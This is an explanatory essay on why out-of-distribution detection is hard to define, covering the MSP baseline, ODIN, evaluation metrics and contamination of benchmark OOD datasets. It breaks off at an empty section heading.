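# Why out-of-distribution detection is hard to define: what counts as the training distribution

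## The task and why a training set does not settle its distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs that take an image and return one label from a fixed list. A classifier learns from a training set, a collection of examples with their correct labels. If its list contains only cats, dogs and ships, it will give one of those labels to a picture of a kitchen, often with high confidence. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives users' selfies and ought to reject them. The stakes are higher for a self-driving car, which should hand control to the driver when it meets a scene unlike anything in its training.

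Machine learning theory usually assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from the same probability distribution P, called the training distribution. P gives a probability to every possible pair of image and label. This is the "i.i.d." assumption, short for independent and identically distributed. Inputs that come from P are in-distribution. OOD detection is for cases where the assumption fails and some inputs come from another distribution, Q.

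A detector has two parts, a score and a threshold. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, writes the score as s(x, f), a number computed from the input x and the model f. The detector flags x as OOD when the score reaches the threshold λ. The score need not be a probability. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gives its top class, so that less confident predictions score higher.

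Researchers distinguish two ways in which Q can differ from P. Semantic shift is a change in what the inputs show, especially the appearance of classes absent from training, as when an animal classifier receives a photo of a house number. Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look or were recorded that leaves their correct labels valid, as when a photo of a dog is blurred. Mukhoti (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection*, defines covariate shift as a change in p(x), the distribution of images, that leaves p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, unchanged. Researchers do not always use the terms this way. Valdenegro-Toro, for example, equates covariate shift with "feature shift" and gives the arrival of new classes as an example of it.

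### Two ways to grade a detector

Suppose a test contains four in-distribution photos, with scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and two OOD photos, with scores 0.5 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.6 catches one OOD photo and raises one false alarm. A different threshold can give a different result, so researchers prefer measures that cover all thresholds at once.

The most common metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random OOD example has a higher score than a random in-distribution one. The six photos make eight such pairs, and the OOD photo has the higher score in seven of them. In the eighth, the OOD photo scores 0.5 and the in-distribution photo scores 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 7/8, or 87.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

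To compute average precision, we go down the ranking from the top and, at each OOD example, record the precision so far, which is the share of examples at or above that score that are OOD. Here the first example is OOD, which gives 1/1, and the second OOD example is third in the ranking, which gives 2/3. The average of the two is 83%. In a large test with the same mix, guessing would score 33%, the share of OOD examples.

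AUROC and average precision diverge when OOD inputs are rare. With ten copies of every in-distribution photo, the AUROC stays at 87.5%, but ten false alarms now rank between the two OOD photos. The precision at the second OOD photo therefore falls to 2/12, and average precision drops to 58%, which is still far better than the roughly 5% expected from guessing. Average precision also depends on which class is being detected, and Yang and colleagues note that both variants are in use. Detecting the in-distribution photos among the original six, with the same scores, gives an average precision of 95%.

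A detector can score high on either measure and still make confident mistakes. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and used clothing images from Fashion-MNIST as the OOD cases. Scoring each input by how widely the network spread its probability over the ten digits gave an AUROC of 0.97, but some of the clothing images still received very low uncertainty. These calculations also all require examples that someone has already sorted into in-distribution and OOD.

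### The literal definition

The name of the task gives a rule for that sorting: an input is OOD if it comes from a distribution other than P. Versions of this rule are still in use. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it for systems that learn by trial and reward, but cautions that the label OOD does not determine what changed. The difference may be in the starting conditions, what the system observes, how its surroundings respond, or the reward.

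A more basic problem with the rule is that nobody has ever observed P. People have only a finite set of examples, which fits many distributions. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, a study of how well classifiers cope with new images, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) posit a "true" distribution behind the data, as is standard, but concede that "we usually lack a precise definition of this distribution". Choosing the distribution that fits best does not help. With no restriction on the choice, the best fit gives equal probability to each training example and none to anything else, which makes every new input OOD.

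*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which a network learns to separate cats from dogs using photos whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. It then receives a photo whose top-left pixel is yellow. One possible rule is to answer "cat" for cats and "dog" for dogs. Another is to do that when the pixel is red and swap the answers when it is yellow. Both rules fit all the training data, so the training examples cannot separate them. The paper compares this to Nelson Goodman's 1946 puzzle about "grue", a made-up colour word for things that are green until some date and blue afterwards. Every green emerald seen before that date supports both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue".

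Choosing P raises the same problem as predicting which rule a network will learn. Going by the data alone, the training distribution probably contains no photos with a yellow corner, since thousands of red corners in a row would be an unlikely coincidence if the colour were free to vary. But someone who wants a cat-and-dog classifier almost certainly does not want it to reject a photo because of one pixel. So the P best supported by the data can differ from the P the user has in mind, and more data of the same kind will not remove the difference.

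The literal definition is also far too easy to satisfy. Any two collections gathered in different ways will differ at least slightly in distribution, and Recht and colleagues showed in 2018 that even a small difference can matter. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, which its creators had picked from a much larger collection called Tiny Images. The team traced every CIFAR-10 image to the search keyword that had produced it, then gathered about 2,000 new images from the same keywords in the same proportions. One author selected the images, as paid students had done for the original set, and another checked them, as the original researchers had.

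All thirty classifiers in that study did worse on the new images. Widely used networks fell from about 93% accuracy to about 85%, far more than the roughly 1.2 points that chance could explain. The shift that caused this drop was hard to find by other means. The researchers inspected the images that most models got wrong and found them all recognisable to people. Adding half of the new images to one network's training set barely improved its accuracy on the other half, from 84.9% to 85.06% in one trial and 85.36% in another. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to ImageNet, a larger set of web photographs, and found drops of 11 to 14 points. The best CIFAR-10 model of that year lost only about three points, from 98.4% to 95.5%. The researchers also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only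 the easiest of their candidate images, which suggests that accuracy depends heavily on how strictly people filter the images.

Under the literal definition, all 2,000 of the new CIFAR-10 images are OOD. They are ordinary photos of cats, ships and frogs from the same source as the training set, and a detector that flagged all of them would be useless in practice. The definition could reasonably require a minimum size of difference, but it would then also need a way to measure that size. In this case, the images looked normal to people, while error rates as much as tripled.

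Even if P were known exactly, the literal definition would have another defect. "Comes from Q" describes how an input was produced, and P and Q can both produce the same input. Suppose P is a fair die and Q is a loaded one that shows a six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time. If half of all rolls come from each die, a six came from the loaded die with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.167), or 75%, and a four with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.167), or about 38%. The literal definition calls one six in-distribution and an identical six OOD, depending on which die produced it. Someone who sees only the face can at best give the probability that it came from each die, and that probability changes with the share of rolls from each. The same problem applies to a photo of a cat that could have come from either of two datasets.

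Scores can also fail completely to reflect a difference between distributions. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) constructs two distributions that differ from P but give a chosen statistic of the input the same distribution as P does. No test that relies on that statistic alone can distinguish the three distributions.

### What CIFAR-10 might stand for

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes (airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). Of these, 50,000 are for training. This describes the data fully but leaves at least four candidates for the distribution P. It could cover only the training images, whatever the collection procedure would return, all small photographs of the ten classes, or all pictures of them in any style. The table applies each reading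 to four new inputs, all shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

| Input | The training images themselves | What the collection procedure would return | All small photographs of the ten kinds | Any picture of the ten kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone photo of a cat | OOD | In-distribution if a rerun today counts, otherwise OOD | In-distribution | In-distribution |
| Pencil sketch of a cat | OOD | Depends on the instructions to labellers | OOD | In-distribution |
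| Photo of a lynx | OOD | Doubtful | Depends on whether "cat" includes wild cats | Depends on whether "cat" includes wild cats |
| Photo of a house number | OOD | OOD | OOD | OOD |

The narrowest reading counts only the training images themselves as in-distribution. It is the only reading that the dataset files alone determine, but hardly anyone would defend it, since it makes CIFAR-10's own test images OOD. Recht and colleagues (2018) found that about 800 of those 10,000 images have a near-duplicate elsewhere in the dataset, but even if these counted as in-distribution, the rest would not.

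The collection procedure is vague at the edges, though it seems the natural candidate for defining the distribution because it produced the data. Tiny Images holds 80 million pictures that search engines returned for some 75,000 nouns. From these, the makers of CIFAR-10 chose relevant nouns for each class and paid students to pick suitable images by written guidelines. It is unclear whether the date is part of this procedure. Recht and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper that CIFAR-10 dates from the late 2000s and that cars, for one, have changed a good deal since. They tried hard to repeat the procedure and found it "astonishingly hard" to reproduce the original test distribution. The procedure also produced a mix of images that no one would guess from the class names. For example, the most common keyword among the airplanes is "stealth bomber".

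Three of the four readings make it hard to say whether a lynx is in distribution. The cat keywords that Recht and colleagues list include *Felis bengalensis*, the leopard cat, a small wild species that accounts for 0.11% of the images, so the procedure did not collect only pets. The lynx is not among their 25 most common cat keywords, so it is rare at best. Defining the distribution as "photographs of the ten kinds" requires knowing what each kind includes, and the class names do not settle that. Krizhevsky specifies that "truck" covers only big trucks and that pickup trucks belong to neither the truck nor the automobile class, but someone who had only the images and the word "truck" could easily decide otherwise.

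*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats such cases as a sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. New classes can be arbitrarily close to the training classes, and no single step turns an in-distribution image into an out-of-distribution one. The paper introduces a dataset of artificial images, divided into 64 subsets of 5,000, in which each image has a level of semantic shift and a level of covariate shift instead of a yes-or-no label. Grading the shift is an improvement, but anyone using a detector with a threshold must still choose where to set it.

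The house number is the only input classified the same way in every column. Published definitions disagree about the other inputs in much the same way as the columns do. Yang and colleagues give the literal definition, then let the application determine what "distribution" means, advising that for most tasks it should mean the distribution of labels. Under that interpretation, a cat of an unfamiliar breed is in-distribution. Valdenegro-Toro defines in-distribution data as the samples and meaning "implied by the training set", and concludes that breeds missing from a training set of cats and dogs are OOD. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, reports the same disagreement among researchers, some of whom count only new classes as OOD while others also count changes of style, context or domain.

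When nobody states what counts as in-distribution, the design of the detector tends to determine it. *p-DkNN* (2022), which describes a detector that compares an input with its nearest neighbours in the training data, calls the precise definition of OOD "elusive" and lays out a range of cases. Clean training samples are at one end and are clearly in-distribution, while data from an unrelated task are at the other. In between are ordinary shifts that a good classifier ought to handle, and adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. Where the paper's own detector draws the line depends on the distance measure, the choice of neighbours and the statistical tests, so different engineering decisions would produce a different in-distribution set from the same training images.

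Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticize the literal definition, which they call "difference-in-distribution". They object partly on safety grounds, because researchers use "out-of-distribution" ambiguously and people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They separate four types of OOD data (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions), sort existing datasets and methods by type, and offer a template for stating which shifts a piece of work considers. The CIFAR-10 cases support their objection. Re-collected cat photos and house numbers both differ in distribution from the training set, but a detector that catches all the house numbers may catch none of the cat photos.

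There are three rival definitions of an OOD input: one that shows a class outside the task, one that is improbable under the training distribution, or one that the model gets wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) calls the third kind "out of model scope".

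## The 2016 papers and the use of other datasets as test cases

Much of the research on OOD detection builds on two papers from 2016, and later authors often cite them together, as *Epistemic Deep Learning* does in one paragraph. One described a safety problem and proposed experiments. The other provided a simple detector and a way to test it, using a second dataset for the OOD cases. This design treats the test split of the model's own dataset as in-distribution and other datasets as OOD, which gave the field a working answer to what counts as the training distribution.

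### The problem of knowing when a model performs badly

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five research problems about accidents with machine-learning systems. The last concerns systems that face conditions unlike those they were trained in. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot, which might use harsh materials in an office because they worked well on factory floors, or try to wash an office pet with soap because the robot had never encountered a pet.

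"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses p0 for the training distribution and p* for the distribution the model encounters in use. Developers usually have many labelled examples from p0 but few or none from p*. The goal is for the model to perform "reasonably" on p*, which means that it should often perform well and should detect when it is performing badly, so that it could act cautiously or request human input.

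Neither requirement depends on where an input came from. A model that does well on p\* meets the goal even if it doesn't detect a change. The methods that Amodei and colleagues review fit this aim. One is importance weighting, which multiplies the weight of each training example by p\*(x)/p0(x). If night photos make up 10% of the training data but 50% of the photos in use, each night photo counts five times. The method assumes that the change is purely a covariate shift, and Amodei and colleagues object that this assumption is untestable. Another method estimates a model's error rate on unlabelled data from p\*. They point out that this may work even if the new data look completely different, because the method then only has to report a high error rate.

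Amodei and colleagues also propose training a state-of-the-art speech recogniser on a standard dataset and making it well calibrated on other test sets, such as noisy and accented speech. A well-calibrated recogniser's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the words it transcribes with 70% confidence are right. An accented sentence still has a correct transcript, so researchers can check the recogniser's output against it. A recogniser that gave low confidence to every accented speaker, including those it transcribed correctly, would fail this test. They use the term "out-of-distribution" several times, but they propose no benchmark that labels every other dataset OOD.

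### The maximum softmax probability

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) cites the safety paper as motivation. It uses the same score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), to predict whether a classifier will get a test example wrong and whether an example comes from a different distribution than the training data.

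A classifier first computes a number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these. Suppose a photo of a cat gives logits of 4 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ship". The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the MSP is 54.6/58.3, or 94%. A photo of a kitchen might give logits of 2, 1 and 0.5, for an MSP of 63%. With a threshold of 80%, the method would accept the cat photo and flag the kitchen photo as OOD. It uses only numbers the classifier already computes and needs no extra training or OOD examples.

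The MSP is a poor guide to the chance that a prediction is right. Exponentials grow quickly, so modest differences between logits produce probabilities near 1. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. But a detector only needs real digits to score higher than noise, and most of them scored above that average. The AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90%.

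In their test, they train a classifier on a dataset's training split, then compute the MSP for examples from the same dataset's test split and from another source. They count the test-split examples as in-distribution and the others as OOD, and calculate the AUROC and the average precision.

But they describe the in-distribution group inconsistently. One passage includes all test examples, and another includes only those the classifier labels correctly. The proportions they report fit the second description better. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, each have 10,000 test images. In the tests against the same scene photographs, in-distribution images make up 33% of the total for CIFAR-10 but only 27% for CIFAR-100, where the classifier gets about 21% of its test images wrong, compared with 5% for CIFAR-10. If they did leave out the errors, the AUROCs are somewhat too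 high, since misclassified images tend to have low MSPs and would have caused false alarms.

### Different meanings of OOD in one set of tests

The paper covers images, text and speech. The table gives a selection of its results, all from 2016 and all for the MSP.

| In-distribution | OOD source | AUROC | Do the classifier's labels still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN, photographs of 397 kinds of scene | 95% | Mostly not |
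| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | No |
| MNIST digits | Omniglot, other handwritten characters | 96% | No |
| MNIST digits | notMNIST, characters in printed typefaces | 85% | No |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 90% | No |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other topics from the same collection | 75% | No |
| IMDB film reviews | Snippets from professional film critics | 94% | Yes |
| IMDB film reviews | Product reviews | 95% | Yes |
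| Newswire | Tweets | 80% | Mostly |
| Newswire | Weblogs | 61% | Yes |
| Clean English speech | The same speech with background noise | 98–100% | Yes |
| Clean English speech | Chinese speech | 85% | Only in part |

The image tests use inputs that have no correct label, such as a printed letter or noise given to a digit classifier. The newsgroup test is a held-out class test, in which the OOD cases are classes that the researchers left out of training. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 topics in a collection of online discussions and used the other five as OOD. These inputs also have no correct label, but they are much closer to the training data because only the subject matter is new. The AUROC fell to 75%. Similar tests on two collections of Reuters news stories were easier, with AUROCs of 92% and 95%.

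The film reviews are different because the classifier's task, deciding whether a review is positive or negative, still applies to them. A professional critic's hostile review is still negative. An AUROC of 94% here means the detector is good at telling full-length amateur reviews from professional snippets. How useful this is depends on how well the classifier handles the snippets, which the paper does not report. If it handles them well, most of the flags are false alarms for the user.

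In the speech tests, Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed the sounds of airports, restaurants, trains and other noisy places into recordings of read English. People could still hear the speakers clearly, but the recogniser's errors more than doubled. This is close to the experiment Amodei and colleagues had proposed, except that Hendrycks and Gimpel scored the detector on how well it identified noisy recordings, not wrong transcripts.

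In a further experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained another kind of network to identify the speech sound in a short stretch of audio. Distortion barely raised its error rate, from 29.69% on the original recordings to 30.43% on the distorted ones. The MSP also became less useful, with an average AUROC of 80% over the noisy recordings and Chinese speech. They then built an "abnormality module", an extra network that learns to tell clean recordings from ones with artificial noise, which raised the average to 97%. They argue that detecting OOD examples may be important even when the examples do not greatly confuse the network. By the standard of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, there was little to detect in the noisy recordings, because the model performed about as well on them as on the originals.

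The paper therefore uses at least three ideas of OOD: inputs without a correct label, inputs from another source, and inputs that resemble the training data less. These agree for photographs of scenes and handwritten digits, but not for weblogs, where the paper has its worst result. The model in that test had learned to label each word's part of speech from *Wall Street Journal* articles. The AUROC for weblogs was 61%, which is "poor" on a rough scale in the paper. In a note under the results, Hendrycks and Gimpel write that "these examples are atypically close to the training distribution." They explain that weblogs are closer in style to newswire than tweets are, and that the detector judges single words in context. Much of a weblog is ordinary English that a newspaper could also have printed.

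The test counts every weblog word as OOD because of where it came from, but the note attributes the low score to the words' similarity to the training data. If similarity can explain a low score, then dissimilarity must explain part of the high ones. The 95% for CIFAR-10 against scenes therefore depends on both the choice of scenes and the quality of the MSP. Weblogs were "atypically" close compared with the other datasets in the paper, but they are just the sort of text that someone might actually give to a newswire tagger.

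### The case for dataset pairs

A dataset pair is a test that uses one dataset as in-distribution and another as OOD. The main argument for the practice is that the alternatives were worse. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write that earlier work on detecting anomalies with deep classifiers often used data that were "low-quality or proprietary". Other researchers cannot check results on proprietary data. Hendrycks co-wrote the survey, so this is partly a judgement on his own work, but the point about access still holds.

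Dataset pairs also take little work to use. Each example is labeled in-distribution or out-of-distribution according to the dataset it came from, so nobody has to decide, for example, whether a lynx is a kind of cat. Anyone can download the same images, run a new detector and compare the results with older ones.

The practice also avoids having to specify P. Computing an AUROC requires only a fresh sample from P, which a random split of the same collection provides whatever P is, and a second sample from elsewhere. The detector does not need a model of P either. Salehi and colleagues credit the 2016 baseline with showing that a classifier, which models only the probability of each label given the input, can detect OOD examples without a model of the inputs. This was an advantage at the time because older methods that estimate how probable an input is were unreliable for images.

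If the second dataset is different enough, the disagreement over P doesn't matter. House numbers are OOD for CIFAR-10 on all four readings of P, so a detector that accepts them as cats and trucks has failed on any of them. The strongest defence of dataset pairs, it seems to me, is that they set a minimum requirement that people with different definitions can share. That defence gives much less reason to rank good detectors by their scores on such pairs, or to expect a high score to carry over to inputs closer to the training data.

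### How ODIN made a list of datasets standard

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, followed the same procedure and stated it formally. They drew each test image from either an in-distribution P or an out-distribution Q, and the detector had to determine which. This is the literal definition of OOD, with a particular dataset standing in for Q.

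Their detector, ODIN, modifies the MSP in two ways. The first is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. For N classes with logits f₁(x) to f_N(x), the score for class i is

S_i(x; T) = exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T).

Setting T to 1 gives the ordinary softmax, while ODIN typically uses 1,000. An example with four classes shows why a high temperature can help. Suppose a photo of a dog gives logits of 8 for "dog", 6 for "cat" and 0 for both "car" and "truck", and a photo of a bedroom gives 5 for one class and 1.5 for each of the others. The ordinary MSP is 88% for the dog and 92% for the bedroom, so the bedroom looks more normal. With T at 1,000, the scores are 0.2511 and 0.2507, so the dog looks more normal. At low temperatures the second-highest logit has the most influence on the score, and the dog's score is lowered by the high logit for "cat".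 At high temperatures the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the rest, which is 6 for the dog and 3.5 for the bedroom. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real photo of a dog, whose output for "dog" was close to that for "cat" but far above those for vehicles.

ODIN's second modification is to shift every pixel in the image by a tiny fixed amount in the direction that raises the top score. ODIN finds this direction by calculating how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel. The score tends to rise more for in-distribution images than for OOD images, which widens the gap between them.

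Liang and colleagues report the false positive rate, which is the share of OOD images a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped images from TinyImageNet (a subset of ImageNet) as the OOD data, ODIN cut this rate from the MSP's 34.7% to 4.3% and raised the AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%. Later work found that the MSP does even worse with many classes. Salehi and colleagues describe an ImageNet experiment in which its average false positive rate, at the same 95% setting, rose from 17% with 50 classes to 77% with 1,000.

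The list of test sets mattered as much to later research as the method did. Liang and colleagues made two sets each from TinyImageNet and LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, one by cropping a patch of 32 by 32 pixels from each image and the other by shrinking the whole image to that size. They added iSUN, a set of 8,925 scene photographs, and two kinds of random noise.

The first version of the paper tuned ODIN separately for each of these, using 1,000 images from the OOD dataset. Someone deploying a detector would rarely have such images. In a revised version, Liang and colleagues used only iSUN for tuning and removed it from the tests. The AUROC for CIFAR-100 against shrunken TinyImageNet images then fell from 90.7% to 85.5%, while the MSP stayed at 70.4%. Most of ODIN's advantage in this test remained, but part of it had apparently come from tuning on images from the same OOD dataset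 used in the test.

The first version also included a held-out class test, in which the researchers trained networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD. ODIN improved one network's AUROC only from 76.6% to 77.8% on this test, but from 84.6% to 96.2% on cropped LSUN images. Liang and colleagues called detection "extremely hard" when both sets of images are of the same kind. The revised paper leaves this test out of its main results, and other researchers adopted the list of separate datasets instead.

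*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers* (2018) follows ODIN's benchmarks and uses the same two types of network. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy* (2019) takes its datasets from both earlier papers, including the cropped and shrunken versions. For *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), the researchers downloaded the TinyImageNet and LSUN images from ODIN's code repository. They also list STL-10 as an OOD dataset, though they note that its classes are almost the same as those of CIFAR-10.

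Hendrycks and Gimpel had written that tying evaluations to their exact datasets was "needless". They suggested that researchers choose a variety of tasks, including text, because results on images might not transfer. But a fixed list makes it easy to compare a new method with the last one, and researchers still use much of ODIN's list. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) tests CIFAR models on cropped LSUN, shrunken LSUN and iSUN, along with house numbers, textures and photographs of places. Researchers also still pair one dataset with another. *Epistemic Deep Learning* uses house numbers as the OOD example for CIFAR-10, and Valdenegro-Toro teaches the subject in 2026 with digits and clothing.

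## What tests against other datasets measure

The AUROC for a dataset pair measures how well a score separates two collections of images. Researchers usually take a high AUROC as evidence that the detector would catch unfamiliar inputs in general. That inference holds only if the score separates the collections because of unfamiliar content, the second collection contains none of the training classes, nobody tuned the detector on it, and another pair or training run would give a similar result. For each of these conditions, critics have found common tests that don't meet it.

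### Separating datasets by their pixels

Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, showed how well a detector can do on ODIN's list of datasets without recognising objects. Their detector fits a mixture of three Gaussians (a weighted sum of three bell curves) to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 in each colour channel, then scores a new image by how probable its pixel values are under these mixtures. Because it models each pixel separately, it has no information about how pixels combine into edges, fur or wheels.

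| OOD images, with CIFAR-10 as in-distribution | Average precision of the pixel model (2020) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.84% | about 50% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 99.03% | about 50% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.06% | about 50% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 99.77% | about 50% |
| iSUN | 99.21% | about 50% |
| One held-out CIFAR-10 class, average of ten tests | 11.17% | about 10% |

The guessing rates differ because CIFAR-10 and each of the datasets on ODIN's list have roughly 10,000 test images, while a single class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10's test images.

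The pixel model is close to perfect on four of the five datasets but barely beats guessing on held-out classes. A ship from the same collection as the training images has ordinary pixel values, even if the model has never seen a ship. So the pixel model must have separated the TinyImageNet and iSUN images by something other than their unfamiliar content. Image processing probably made some of them easy to separate. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 detectors, leaves out the shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet sets because they contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial.

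Cropped LSUN is the exception. Ahmed and Courville found that most of its images are patches of nearly uniform colour and texture, such as a piece of wall. The average colour is similar to CIFAR-10's but varies less, so the pixel values sit near the middle of the range that is likely under the mixture. Another crude cue, the amount of edge in an image, gave an average precision of about 87.5% on its own. Ahmed and Courville chose that cue after inspecting the dataset, which someone deploying a detector could not do, but the result confirms that the difference is superficial.

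This doesn't prove that the MSP or ODIN relies on pixel statistics. The MSP averaged about 35% in the same held-out class tests, so a classifier's confidence does carry information that the pixel model lacks. But a detector could score 99% on shrunken LSUN without using any of that information, so the score doesn't show how much of it the detector used.

Ahmed and Courville argue that every dataset carries traces of how people collected and curated it, citing *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011). These traces come from photographers' habits, search engines and the instructions given to labellers. TinyImageNet has them too, although it might seem a fairer choice than scenes or house numbers because it shows objects, as CIFAR-10 does. Researchers who compare detectors on dataset pairs may therefore be favouring the detector that best recognises how another team built its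 dataset.

The obvious remedy is to take both sets of images from one source. Zhang and colleagues therefore use CIFAR-100 as an OOD set for CIFAR-10, since both are subsets of Tiny Images. They don't split a single dataset by class because they think training on six classes and testing on four is too small a task to represent real problems.

### OOD sets that contain the training classes

Ahmed and Courville also noticed that TinyImageNet includes dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. A detector that accepts a TinyImageNet dog loses points even though the classifier has a correct label for it. Yang, Wang and colleagues removed 1,207 of TinyImageNet's 10,000 test images for overlapping with CIFAR-10 when they built the first version of the benchmark in *OpenOOD* (2022). They removed 2,502 when the training set was CIFAR-100.

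Overlap of this size limits the score a detector can get by judging classes correctly. If 12% of the OOD images show training classes, an ideal detector ranks all the other OOD images above every in-distribution image, but ranks the overlapping 12% no higher, on average, than the in-distribution images. Its AUROC is 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 0.5, or 94%. ODIN's 99.1% on cropped TinyImageNet images is above that limit. The comparison is rough because cropping may have cut some animals out of the picture, but it suggests that ODIN separated the datasets partly by something other than class.

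The problem is worse for ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet, because its 1,000 classes cover so much of what people photograph. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random images from each OOD set that researchers commonly pair with it, and counted an image as in-distribution if it showed an object from any ImageNet class, even in the background. In-distribution images made up 59.5% of the sample from Places (scenes), 57.0% from Species (animals, plants and fungi) and 25.6% from Textures. The figure was 20.2% for ImageNet-O, a set of images that researchers had picked because a classifier was confidently wrong about them. It was low only for OpenImage-O (4.9%) and a set of plant photographs from iNaturalist (2.5%).

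Some of this overlap is visible in the category names. Places has a class called "hayfield" and ImageNet has one called "hay". The largest group in Species is fungi, which mostly overlaps with ImageNet's "mushroom". Other overlap is accidental, such as the zebras in the "striped" class of Textures.

Contamination can also make a better classifier look worse. In one photo of a flying fox, a Vision Transformer (ViT), a strong modern type of network, recognised the oranges in the background with high confidence, so the test recorded a failure to detect an OOD image. An older network, ResNet-50, misclassified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the test counted this as a correct rejection.

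Whether the ViT's answer should count as an error depends on the definition of OOD. "Orange" is a correct label for something in the photo, but a user who wanted to know about the animal would probably have preferred a warning. Bitterwolf and colleagues state their rule, and their contamination figures depend on it. A rule that considered only the main subject of each photo would give lower figures, although it would still count the hayfields and mushrooms as contamination.

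To see how much the overlap distorted scores, they removed the in-distribution images from their samples and retested the MSP and the Mahalanobis detector on a ViT. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's internal features lie from the nearest class centre, adjusting for how widely the training features spread in each direction. On Species, the false positive rate fell by 25.6 points for the MSP and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis detector. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had therefore made the Mahalanobis detector's lead look smaller than it was. More than 85% of the Species images that one strong detector had supposedly accepted by mistake contained ImageNet objects.

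Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a replacement called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked each image themselves instead of hiring labellers, and dropped anything ambiguous. For example, they did not count photos of the Sumatran orangutan as OOD. The keywords for the relevant ImageNet class include both *Pongo pygmaeus*, which is only the Bornean species, and the broader word "orangutan", so a detector should not lose points for classing a Sumatran orangutan as in-distribution.

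With a ViT, the best detector on the older sets was ViM, which combines a network's logits with its internal features. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis detector was best, with an average false positive rate of 27.5% against ViM's 32.6%. The two tied at 22.4% on cleaned samples of the older sets, so both the cleaning and the choice of new classes seem to affect the ranking.

The choice of what to test against can't be neutral. Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can draw a random sample of the concepts that might appear in a model's inputs, and they recommend publishing results for each class as well as the average. The best detector in their tests wrongly accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often misclassified as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels.

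Zhang and colleagues offer a formal definition that would rule out contaminated test sets. A distribution Q is OOD relative to P if, for every δ below 1, some region contains more than δ of Q's probability and practically none of P's. If Q drew 10% of its examples from P, it would not qualify, because no region would meet this condition for δ = 0.95. The loaded die in the earlier example doesn't qualify either, because a fair die can show all the same faces. This definition fixes the literal definition's problem with identical inputs, but it requires P and Q to have almost no overlap.

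Zhang and colleagues' own ImageNet benchmark may not meet this standard. It includes SSB-hard, a set of 1,000 classes from ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet collection of about 21,000 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that 41.6% of the images in SSB-hard were in-distribution. Zhang and colleagues use 980 of the 1,000 classes, so their version may be somewhat cleaner. But if the share is still near 42%, even a detector that identified every image's class perfectly would get an AUROC of only about 79% on it.

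### Tuning on one OOD dataset

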